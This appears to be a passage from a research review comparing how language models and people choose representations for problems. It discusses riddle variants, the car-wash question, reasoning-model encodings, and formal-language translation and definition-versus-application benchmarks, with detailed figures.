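Language models can also get stuck on a familiar but unsuitable representation. In *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2025) asked models and people about everyday situations. The models sometimes answered correctly for the wrong reason, and sometimes made serious errors by applying the wrong representation of the situation, often much as people did.

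A larger study by the same researchers, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), compared 142 people with 46 language models. One question asked whether soup on a table gets warmer or colder when someone turns on the stove. People and models often chose "warmer", as if the soup were on the stove. But when told that the soup got colder and asked where it had been, people usually chose the table. They knew that a stove doesn't heat soup on a table, but often didn't use this knowledge to answer the first question.

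The kind of food also mattered. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people correctly said it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when the food was stew. People may picture stew on a stove more readily than coffee. Some may also have reasoned that nobody would mention the stove unless it affected the stew, in which case they made a sensible guess about a badly told story. A further group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again, so the mistakes weren't just carelessness.

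People answered 71% of the questions correctly. Gemma-4-12b, the model whose errors were most like theirs, scored 61%, while GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%. Studdiford and Lupyan also switched off some of Gemma's attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from other tokens. Some heads responded mainly to the objects in a story and others mainly to the relations between them. Switching off the object heads made Gemma's answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. So Gemma encoded the relations, but its resemblance to people depended more on the particular objects.

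Riddles test mental set more directly, because so many of them appear in models' training data. In one old riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and each takes one home. The answer is that they are a grandfather, a father and a son. If they catch four fish, there is nothing to explain, since they may be four people. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered 30 riddles in this way and gave both versions to nine language models and 100 people. The models solved 84.9% of the originals but only 50.7% of the altered versions, while people solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick.

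To test whether memorization was responsible, the researchers gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better the models had memorized a riddle, the more likely they were to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This resembles Luchins's result, in which practice with one method made people worse at a problem that needed a different one.

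The comparison with people is of limited use because the researchers left out answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the remaining participants had no remembered answer to interfere. A fair comparison would require teaching people the original riddles first. A few of the altered versions have no clear answer, such as "Has keys and can open locks. What am I?" The models had to answer with extended reasoning switched off, so the results don't show how well they would do with it on. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the other models, with 91% correct across both versions.

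Earlier tests also found that models do worse on altered puzzles. In *Phantom Recall* (2025), the best of 11 models were nearly perfect on well-known logic puzzles but did much worse when small changes made the puzzles trivial. Prompts that asked for structured thinking helped but did not close the gap. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used similar "unpuzzles", but its puzzle writers had to check that large models still gave the old answer and try again if they didn't. Because of this selection, the set provides good examples of failures but a poor estimate of how common they are.

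### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, people on social media began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get their car washed. Many models recommended walking because the car wash was close. They treated the question as one about a short journey, although the car also had to get there.

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question 20 times under each of six conditions. With no other instructions, the model never recommended driving. Adding details about the user's car and where it was parked raised the success rate to 30%. An instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised the rate to 85%, even though that instruction contained no information about the car. Stating the goal first apparently helped the model infer what the goal required.

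This remedy was much less reliable inside longer prompts. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving 100 times out of 100 when given the same instruction alone. When the instruction was placed inside two longer prompts, the model recommended driving 0 out of 20 times with one and 6 out of 20 with the other. Only two of those six correct answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, and five other answers mentioned this but didn't recommend driving.

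So a model can answer "drive" without having recognised that the car needs to be there. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with downloadable weights on trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive". Distance had nearly the same effect on both trips, although it should matter only for the coffee shop. The need for the car made driving more likely by a roughly constant amount at every distance. Six of the models preferred walking to a car wash 100 metres away in every phrasing of the question.

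The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly preferred driving, but distance affected its answer in the same way. It got the right answer because its preference for walking happened to be weak enough for the car wash to outweigh it. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it favoured walking by odds of only about 2.5 to 1. The car wash multiplied those odds by roughly 0.08, which left odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of driving.

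Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing questions in pairs. If you are going to the car wash only to buy a gift card, you can walk, so a model that takes the hidden requirement into account should change its answer. They wrote 100 pairs in which a small edit removes such a requirement, for example by replacing a heavy couch with a lamp. A model's score is how often it chooses the option the requirement calls for, such as driving, when the requirement is present, minus how often it chooses that option when the requirement is removed. A model that always answers "drive" scores 100% − 100% = 0.

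| | Chose that option when required | Chose it when not required | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

The human figures are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only pairs on which most raters agreed. The models, in their July 2026 versions, more often added a nonexistent requirement than missed a real one. But problems like the car wash, in which an object has to be at the destination, remained hard, and only 47% of GPT-5.4's answers to them were correct. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models tested recommended driving 46% of the time on average.

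Pairing the questions also changes how effective the remedies appear. Li and colleagues tried three general instructions on four models, including one to list the conditions for reaching the goal. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and model reliably improved the difference in the last column, by about 4 points. Jo's experiment didn't include a version of the question in which walking was right, so it can't show whether the successful instruction improved the model's judgement or just made it more likely to say "drive".

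In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested slightly newer models on 1,145 requests that couldn't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The requests included plenty of numbers to calculate with. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the problem and declined to carry on in 54.8% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%, while eight of the 12 models did so in less than 30%. The test overstates how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers selected requests that a strong model had already failed.

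Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the knowledge their answers seem to lack. They took answers in which four models had noticed the problem with a request but done the task anyway, and asked the models about the relevant fact on its own. More than 90% of the new answers were right. This is good evidence that noticing a problem doesn't always change what a model does. It is weaker evidence about answers that never mentioned the problem, because the follow-up left those out. They made up 31.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers.

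These tests show that the failure persisted in leading models from the spring of 2026, well after the question had become famous. None of the tests includes GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, so they don't show whether the newest models still fail.

### How QwQ-32B's encodings change as it reasons

A model that starts with the wrong meaning for a word may correct it while it works. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, looked for such corrections inside QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model released in 2025. They used Blocksworld, a planning task in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by picking them up, putting them down, stacking and unstacking them. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules but renames the actions and the relations between blocks. For example, "pick up" might become "attack", and "is on top of" might become "craves".

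QwQ solved 96% of 300 ordinary puzzles but only 35% with the first set of disguised names. Across 15 sets of names, its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. It did worst when the new names suggested a coherent story, such as planting and harvesting, and better when they had little to do with one another. The names' existing meanings seem to have made it harder to use their new ones, as with Duncker's full boxes.

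The researchers followed each action through QwQ's chain of thought, which often ran to more than 15,000 tokens. Every 200 tokens, they averaged the model's activations at recent mentions of the action and subtracted the average for all the actions, to isolate what was distinctive about each. They compared the results across sets of names, using the same length-adjusted similarity score as the first stage of MAC/FAC. The encoding of "attack", which stood for picking up, grew more similar to the encodings of other words for that action and less similar to those of words for other actions. The change levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, around when QwQ typically stopped examining single actions and began to build plans.

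This could have been a by-product of reading a long text about blocks. To test whether it mattered, Kharlapenko and colleagues took late encodings from 40 puzzles that QwQ had solved and added them to its activations early in its reasoning on 100 other puzzles. Wherever an action's name appeared between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, they replaced the activations with a mixture,

new = ⅔ × original + ⅓ × late encoding,

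and rescaled it to the original length. QwQ then carried on reasoning as usual. In the later layers, encodings averaged over all the sets of names improved accuracy most, encodings from the same set came second, and random numbers helped least. The largest gains were about 10 percentage points, but the average gain was smaller, and some sets of names hardly responded.

Random changes to the early layers also improved accuracy. The researchers suggest that these changes disrupted the everyday meanings of the words. If so, part of the benefit comes from losing the old encoding rather than gaining a better one. In the opposite test, with the best choice of layers, subtracting the late encodings reduced accuracy by 2.9 percentage points more than subtracting encodings of the wrong actions.

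The interventions are therefore evidence that the change contributes to QwQ's success, but probably not that it explains most of that success. QwQ still solved a reasonable share of puzzles when the researchers gave every action the same encoding, so it must have had other ways to keep track of the rules. The change also isn't unique to reasoning models. When QwQ's base model read the same chains of thought, its encodings shifted in much the same way, although the base model could not have usefully written such long chains itself.

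In Ohlsson's terms, QwQ re-encodes the actions, but gradually and with a lot of help. The prompt describes what each disguised action does, so the model only has to stop treating "attack" as an attack. By contrast, the car-wash question doesn't state that the car has to come along.

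## Choosing a representation by its benefit and cost

A solver can't try every concept they know on every problem. Someone who knew a thousand concepts and spent one second on each would take almost 17 minutes before starting on the problem, and it often takes longer than a second to see that a good idea is useful. So a solver has to weigh how much a representation would help against the effort of finding and using it, even if that sometimes means missing the best one.

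### What a simplified representation is worth

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, turned this trade-off into a formula. In their theory, a person in a complicated situation picks out a few of its details and plans as if nothing else existed. The plan then has to work in the real situation. Someone may plan to pull a coffee table across the living room without thinking about the couch behind them, and stumble over it. The value of representing only a set of details *c* is

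VOR(*c*) = U(π*c*) − |*c*|

Here π*c* is the best plan for a world that contains only those details, and U(π*c*) is how well that plan works in the real world. The number of details, |*c*|, stands for the effort of keeping them in mind.

Take an invented maze with three routes to the goal, of 6, 8 and 10 steps. Obstacle A blocks the 6-step route halfway along, obstacle B blocks the 8-step route halfway along, and obstacle C stands in a corner that no route passes. Each step costs 1 point, and so does each obstacle the walker keeps in mind while planning. A walker who bumps into an obstacle goes back to the start and takes the next shortest route. (The basic model of Ho and colleagues has no such second attempt and simply scores the original plan in the real maze.)

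| Obstacles in mind | What happens | Steps | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bumps into A, then B, then takes the long route | 6 + 8 + 10 = 24 | −24 |
| A | Bumps into B, then takes the long route | 8 + 10 = 18 | −19 |
| B | Bumps into A, then takes the long route | 6 + 10 = 16 | −17 |
| A and B | Takes the long route at once | 10 | −12 |
| A, B and C | Takes the long route at once | 10 | −13 |

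The best representation includes A and B but leaves out C, which is just as visible, though this depends on how hard it is to keep things in mind. If keeping each obstacle in mind counts as much as 7 steps, including both A and B scores −10 − 14 = −24, no better than ignoring everything, while including only B scores −16 − 7 = −23. A tired or distracted walker might then do best to remember only B and bump into A. So a single mistake doesn't show that someone selected badly, because the representation that led to it may still be the best one, given the effort of keeping more in mind.

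To test the theory, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each, and rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. In the model, people usually, but not always, choose the more valuable representations, so each obstacle has a probability of being noticed. People reported more awareness of the obstacles with higher probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness was about 0.13 higher for each increase of one standard deviation in the model's probability.

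Another experiment used mazes in which some obstacles lay far from the best route but still mattered for planning it, as A and B do in the example. After each maze, the 78 participants saw pairs of obstacles and had to say which one in each pair had been in the maze. The theory predicted how accurate and how confident they were.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people remembered these obstacles only because the obstacles stood out or because people had moved past them. They showed the same pictures to new people for the same length of time without asking them to plan, and had others follow "breadcrumbs" along a route that an earlier participant had taken. The theory still helped predict what the planners remembered after the researchers accounted for what these two groups remembered. When people had to uncover hidden obstacles with a mouse, the theory also predicted which ones they looked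 at and for how long.

The researchers compared the theory with ten rival predictors, including an obstacle's distance from the route and how often a step-by-step search would run into it. On each of nine measures of awareness, memory and looking, removing the value-guided predictor worsened the fit the most or second most. Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, found a similar trade-off when people simplify by predicting where a choice will eventually lead without imagining each step. People relied on this simplification less when the task made it less useful. Most of this evidence comes from simple artificial tasks, although *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the theory to driving, where someone about to overtake needs to think about more than the car in front.

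Ho and colleagues leave open how people find good representations. Their computer model makes a plan for every possible set of obstacles, so it needs 128 plans for seven obstacles and more than a billion for 30. Planning once with all the obstacles included would take far less computation.

The theory also covers only dropping details from a description, not forming a new one. To find out whether dominoes can cover the mutilated chessboard, for example, a solver gains little by ignoring some of the squares and has to count the squares of each colour instead.

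### Predicting which strategy will work

A full comparison of costs and benefits would often take longer than just using the most accurate strategy. According to *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, finding the best way to think is so costly that a founder of this line of research eventually gave up on it. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, proposed a cheaper method. People learn to predict how well each strategy will do from features of the problem that they can see at once, and they choose the strategy with the highest

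predicted reward − value of time × predicted duration.

Each prediction is a weighted sum of the features, and the weights change with experience. The model also adds randomness to its estimates, especially for strategies it has rarely used. As a result, it sometimes tries unfamiliar strategies, which it must do to learn whether they are better. Lieder and Griffiths think the brain could make such a choice within a fraction of a second.

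They tested the theory with two ways to sort a list of numbers. In cocktail sort, a person sweeps back and forth through the list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. In merge sort, they sort small groups and merge them into larger ones. Pilot tests with 200 people gave these average times in seconds:

cocktail sort: 19.59 + 0.19 × comparisons + 0.31 × moves

merge sort: 13.98 + 1.10 × comparisons + 0.52 × moves

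For a completely reversed list of 32 numbers, the textbook version of cocktail sort needs 496 comparisons and 496 swaps, which take about 268 seconds if each swap counts as a move. Merge sort needs 80 comparisons and 160 moves, which take about 185 seconds. If the list is already in order, merge sort takes just as long, but cocktail sort needs only 31 comparisons and takes about 25 seconds. So a person can predict which method will be faster from the length of the list and how nearly sorted it is.

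In the main experiment, 100 people practised both methods and then chose one for each of 18 lists. For long lists in nearly reverse order, they chose merge sort, the faster method, 82% of the time. Several older theories predicted that people would consistently fail to adapt their choices to the list. In two of these theories, people learn only which strategy works best on average. Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014), who first reported the experiment, concluded that people quickly learn to choose well.

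### Misleading features and missing candidates

Sorting suits this theory because the length and order of a list determine which method is faster and are easy to see. In many word problems, the easiest features to see are the setting and the objects, which the undergraduates in Chi, Feltovich and Glaser's experiment used to group physics problems. In a textbook, these features may predict the right method even if they are unrelated to why it works. More practice with the same textbook would then strengthen the bad habit of choosing a method by these features.

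Solvers may also be unable to see a useful feature until they change representation. Counting colours settles the domino problem if there are more dark squares than light ones, but only someone already thinking about colours will notice the difference.

The right representation may also never enter the comparison. The first section's selection rate, *s*, is really a product,

*s* = *a* · *p*

where *a* is the chance that the right representation is among the solver's candidates and *p* is the chance that the solver then picks it. In the sorting experiment, people had just learned both methods and had to choose between them, so *a* was 1 and the 82% measures *p*. By contrast, most of the students who memorised the fortress story never considered using it for the tumour problem. Their *a* was low, and being better at comparing candidates wouldn't have helped them.

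### Systems that select a language or format

Engineers can have a language model choose a representation as a separate step. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning*, had GPT-4 pick one of three formal languages for each logic problem. The options were first-order logic, which suits statements about all or some things of a kind; logic programming, which works with facts and if–then rules; and Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which uses true-or-false variables with constraints on them. GPT-4 then translated the problem into that language, and a separate program called a solver worked out the answer.

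In two of the benchmarks, ProntoQA and ProofWriter, the task is to decide whether a statement follows from some facts and rules. The third, LogicalDeduction, consists of puzzles about the order of objects. The researchers also mixed 100 problems from each benchmark.

| Correct answers | ProntoQA | ProofWriter | LogicalDeduction | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always logic programming | 93.6% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 69.3% |
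| Always first-order logic | 98.8% | 95.5% | 42.0% | 79.7% |
| Always SAT | 80.6% | 63.8% | 90.0% | 78.7% |
| Random choice | 88.8% | 77.5% | 53.3% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4's choice | 99.8% | 96.0% | 91.3% | 96.0% |

An unsuitable language often made the translation fail. When GPT-4 had to use first-order logic for LogicalDeduction, the solver could run only 32% of its translations, but 88.75% of the answers from those were correct. The overall score was 42%, as we would expect if the remaining answers were random guesses among five options (0.32 × 0.8875 + 0.68 × 0.20 = 0.42). GPT-4 did much better on the same puzzles in SAT, which suggests that the choice of language contributed to failures that might otherwise look like poor execution.

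On the mixed problems, GPT-4's choices beat the best single language by 16 percentage points. But simply using first-order logic for the first two benchmarks and SAT for the third would do nearly as well, averaging about 95%, so GPT-4 had to do little more than recognise puzzles about order. Its instructions made this easy by listing "X is to the left of Y" as a typical pattern for SAT. Reworded problems like those of Pellegrino and Mauro would be a harder test.

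In *GTA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models 24 kinds of problem about graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them, like towns and roads. They presented the problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points, in four formats: ordinary prose, a fixed template, a list of each point's neighbours, and a table with an entry for every pair of points. All four contain the same information, but none was best for everything. Prose tended to work best for graphs with few links and the table for graphs with many. The template suited trees, which are connected graphs without loops, and the list of neighbours suited path-finding. When models had to say whether two points in a graph with few links were connected, accuracy ranged from 60.5% to 89.1% depending on the format.

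The three models tested this way, none of them a reasoning model, did worse when given all four formats at once than when given only the best one. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, fell from 47.6% to 40.3%. Supplying every representation therefore doesn't remove the need to select one, at least for these models.

Xu and colleagues then built an agent that selects the format. To make the selector, they ran training problems in all four formats and trained a copy of the language model Phi-4 to prefer the formats that had led to correct answers. Other parts of the agent plan the solution and break it into steps, which an unmodified copy of Phi-4 carries out. The agent solved 69.1% of the easier problems, compared with 53.5% for Phi-4 alone. Replacing the selector with one fixed format lowered this to 58.2%, and replacing it with a table of the format that usually works best for each type of problem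 lowered it to 64.5%. The selector works much as Lieder and Griffiths's theory describes, by learning to predict success from features of the problem, except that time was not a factor in its training.

The format mattered less for the strongest models in the study. The gap between the best and worst formats was 9.2 points for QwQ-32B, but only 2.8 for o3-mini and 1.9 for DeepSeek-R1. These two models may be better at working with whatever format they get, though they also had less room to improve on the easier problems.

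The researchers supplied the candidates in both systems, so *a* was again 1. The graph problems also describe their graphs explicitly, so the selector never has to recognise that a story about flights or friendships can be treated as a graph.

### Does translating a problem into code help?

Wang and colleagues compared formal languages with one another, but not with letting GPT-4 answer directly. Early results suggested that formal languages were clearly better than direct answers. In *Reliable Reasoning Beyond Natural Language*, Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi (2024) gave GPT-4 constraint problems to solve either in plain text or by writing code in Prolog, a logic programming language. There were only 12 problems, and GPT-4 solved one (8%) in text and all 12 with Prolog.

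In one problem, Bob is seventh in a queue and four people stand between him and Alex. Alex could be second or twelfth, but only second fits the remaining clues. When reasoning in text, the models considered only the case where Alex is behind Bob, whereas a Prolog program tries both. Prolog's advantage was smaller on problems that required following a procedure, such as filling cinema seats according to a rule. GPT-4 solved 66.7% of those with Prolog. GPT-3.5 wrote correct code for only half of the constraint problems.

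More recent models often do better without a formal language. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on scheduling meetings, planning trips and solving logic puzzles. The models either answered directly or wrote a program to find the answer, and they could revise the program up to five times if it crashed or found no solution. For the four reasoning models, which included GPT-5, writing a program gave worse results than answering directly in 12 of 16 combinations of model and task. For the other two models, it gave worse results in 4 of 8.

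The programs also got worse as problems grew, even though writing down the constraints should be easier than searching for a solution. The number of possible solutions grows much faster than the length of the description. In 10 of 12 cases, accuracy on the 20% of problems with the most constraints was less than half the accuracy on the 20% with the fewest. Most errors the researchers examined came from getting a constraint wrong, such as the time a meeting had to end. A solver can't correct these errors because it solves whatever problem the program describes.

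Sometimes the models worked out an answer in their chain of thought and then wrote a program that only printed it, without using the formal representation. Explicitly telling a model to use a representation therefore doesn't guarantee that it will, and researchers who want to measure cued use have to check the program as well as the answer.

Formal languages still helped a great deal in one test on harder problems. In *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability*, Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026) used problems with both strict rules and preferences. They had models write code for MaxSAT, an extension of SAT in which each broken preference adds a penalty and the solver finds the solution with the lowest total. An answer counted as correct only if it followed every rule and no other solution had a lower total penalty.

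In one example, a machine has to run six jobs, numbered 0 to 5, one at a time. Job 1 should start at time 0, but jobs 2 and 3 have to come before it, so every valid schedule misses that deadline. Running the jobs in the order 5, 0, 3, 4, 2, 1 misses no other deadline. Without code, GPT-5.5 proposed an invalid schedule that put job 1 before job 2.

The full test had 100 problems of each of three kinds. In independent-set problems, the model must choose points in a graph so that no two are linked. In set-cover problems, it must choose sets that together contain all the required items.

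| Correct answers | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Ordinary Python | MaxSAT code | Plan, then MaxSAT code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 4% | 11% | 36% | 56% |
| Independent set, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 2% | 13% | 32% | 51% |
| Scheduling, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 1% | 14% | 44% | 59% |
| Scheduling, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 41% | 56% |
| Set cover, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 36% | 46% | 79% | 87% |
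| Set cover, GPT-5.5 | 29% | 33% | 45% | 76% | 82% |

The comparison somewhat favours MaxSAT, because the models could revise code that failed to run. When answering directly, both models failed every independent-set and scheduling problem, even those without preferences, yet solved about 90% of the set-cover problems without preferences. These zeros look suspicious, and something other than difficulty, such as the required answer format, may have contributed to them. Both models came out in the first half of 2026 and have since had successors, so their scores may well understate what the newest models can do without a solver.

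Even with MaxSAT, preferences were hard to translate. Gemini's code solved every independent-set problem without preferences, but at most 20% with each of the three sets of preferences. Writing a plan first raised these scores to between 40% and 44%. But planning hurt some weaker models. Qwen3-Coder's score on scheduling fell from 22% to 4%.

The different goals probably explain much of the disagreement between the 2025 and 2026 results. Amonkar and colleagues mostly accepted any plan that satisfied the constraints, and a reasoning model can often find and check such a plan. To find the best solution, the model must also confirm that no better one exists, which a MaxSAT solver does automatically. Stronger models can also succeed more often both with and without a formal representation, so a translation step that helped GPT-4 may hurt a later model on the same kind of problem.

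Small models working without a solver can also satisfy the easy constraints but miss the important ones. Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, asked models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to set the output of generators in a power grid. The models met about 55% to 60% of the constraints, regardless of their size or whether they were reasoning models. In one typical case, a version of DeepSeek-R1 kept every generator within its limits and almost every voltage in range, but satisfied the equations for how power flows through the grid at only 7.5% of the points it had to balance.

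## Tests of definition against application in language models

When a language model gets a problem wrong, it may not know the concept that the problem requires. Researchers can check this by asking the model to define the concept and then to apply it. If a model correctly explains what a haiku is but then writes one with the wrong number of syllables, it failed for some reason other than not knowing the definition.

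### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from the idea that an exam can test people's understanding of a concept with a tiny fraction of the possible questions, because people tend to misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions are enough to expose the mistake.

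An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A "keystone set" is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that matches *f*\* on those questions matches it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation differs from *f*\* elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, fake settlements that were only façades.

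Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones. They chose 32 concepts, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy, from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. Seven models defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then did three kinds of task. In classification, they had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, they had to produce an instance under constraints, such as a game with a given number of players. In editing, they had to change an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

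The "potemkin rate" is based on how often a model got these questions wrong, counting only concepts it had defined correctly. Classification questions have two possible answers, so a model that only guesses gets about half of them wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore doubled the error rate for classification, so that guessing gives a potemkin rate of 1. They did not double the rates for generation and editing. A model that answers 145 of 200 classification questions correctly gets 27.5% wrong, so its potemkin rate is 0.55, which was the average for the seven models.

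| | Classification: potemkin rate | Classification: errors | Generation: errors | Editing: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The doubling makes classification look like the hardest task, although the models made the fewest errors on it. A reader who sees 0.55 beside 94.2% could easily conclude that the models got most of the questions wrong. Doubling does make sense if a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest. It then gets (1 − *k*)/2 of them wrong, so doubling the error rate gives 1 − *k*, the share it guessed. But a model can also be confidently wrong, and then the doubled figure no longer measures guessing. The plain error rates are easier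 to interpret and are still high.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept or no consistent idea. They asked a model to write an instance or a non-instance of a concept, and then asked it in a separate conversation whether that text was an instance. GPT-4o was inconsistent in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were inconsistent in 2% or less. (The published scores are twice as high, for the same reason as before.) Yet DeepSeek-R1 got more than half of the editing questions wrong, so a consistent model can still make many mistakes.

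In another test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded their own answers. Grades and answers disagreed 31% of the time, which Mancoridis and colleagues double to report a potemkin rate of at least 0.62. Each disagreement shows that the model made a mistake in either answering or grading, so it made one at least 31% of the time. The doubled figure isn't a lower limit in the same sense, because it again assumes that the model either knows or guesses.

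### From errors to a lack of understanding

Some of the questions are hard to interpret. One question in *Potemkin Understanding*, the Stanford AIMS Lab's online copy of the benchmark, is about a couple on a first date who can each dress up or dress down. The models had to change the payoffs to make the game symmetric, meaning that a player's payoff depends on what the two players do but not on who does it. Gemini 2.0 gave each player a payoff of 2 if they both dressed up, 5 if they both dressed down and −10 otherwise. This game appears to be symmetric, but the graders marked the answer wrong.

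Another question starts from a woman's complaint on Reddit that her husband wouldn't try her cake. The models had to add one line of dialogue to make it obvious that the IKEA effect, people's tendency to overvalue things they have made, was absent. No model succeeded, but many people who know what the IKEA effect is might struggle too. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they didn't give the test to people.

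That comparison matters because the argument depends on the claim that people who can define a concept can also use it. But people have inert knowledge too, and if a student can recite a definition without being able to use it, a definition isn't a keystone for people either.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. When they required models to answer some classification questions correctly as well as define the concept, later performance improved only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got all of the next ten questions right. If errors are independent, a model that is right 95% of the time would pass this test 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and one that is right 72.5% of the time would pass 4% of the time.

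The formal definition is stricter still, because an interpretation that differs from *f*\* on even one text is incorrect. Under this definition, a poet who once miscounts the syllables in a haiku doesn't understand haikus, even if the error was only a slip. The results show that being able to define a concept is a poor guide to how reliably these models use it. But they don't show that the models had no understanding, since the models classified almost three-quarters of the examples correctly.

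The test also provides little evidence about selection, because each task names the concept. A model asked whether a text is an example of the sunk cost fallacy doesn't have to identify that concept as relevant. In this report's terms, the benchmark compares several ways of showing possession of a concept, and its results show that a model can succeed at one and fail at another.

### Recognising a belief and predicting an action

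Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, studied a task in which the question does not name the concept the model needs. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. One of the benchmarks they used, SimpleToM, consists of two-sentence stories with three questions each. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, if she pays, whether that is reasonable.

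Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, answered 99.4% of the first kind of question correctly but only 27.5% of the other two kinds combined. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model systematically favoured the wrong option, as if Mary knew everything in the story. This looks like a failure of selection, in which the model represents the facts of the situation but not who knows them.

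However, the 99.4% score is weaker evidence than it seems. Every story is about someone who doesn't know something, so the right answer to the first question is apparently always "no", and a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. A better test would include stories in which Mary has seen the mould, much as the car-wash questions need to be paired with questions in which walking is fine.

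Saxena and colleagues tried several kinds of help. The reminder in the table below puts the first question and the model's own answer before the next question. The answered example is another question about what someone will do, shown with its answer. For the extra training, the researchers briefly adjusted a small set of added weights on the same answered example, then reset those weights before the next question.

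| Help given to Llama-3.1-8B | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| Instruction to think step by step | 100.0% | 32.7% | 38.3% |
| Reminder | 99.2% | 63.2% | 34.0% |
| Answered example | 99.4% | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| Extra training | 99.2% | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| Reminder and extra training | 99.8% | 69.7% | 33.7% |

The reminder more than doubled the number of correct predictions, although it contained only what the model had just worked out. This is good evidence that the model often failed to use information it could produce. But the reminder barely helped the model judge whether the action was reasonable, and the answered example made those judgements worse. The model may have learned from the example which kind of answer to give, rather than anything about beliefs.

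The instruction to think step by step probably had little chance to help, because the model apparently didn't write any reasoning before answering in this condition. Saxena and colleagues chose each answer by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the options.

The tests also covered two other models, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-oss-20B, and two other benchmarks that separate recognition from application. In OpenToM, models identify a character's attitude or work out the consequences of an event from the character's point of view. In DynToM, they identify a character's state of mind in one of five scenes or say how it changes from scene to scene.

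| | Recognition | Application, no help | Application, answered examples | Application, best method with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM, Qwen | 83.4% | 62.4% | 53.0% | 76.4% |
| SimpleToM, Llama | 99.4% | 27.5% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| SimpleToM, GPT-oss | 100.0% | 36.4% | 50.1% | 48.0% |
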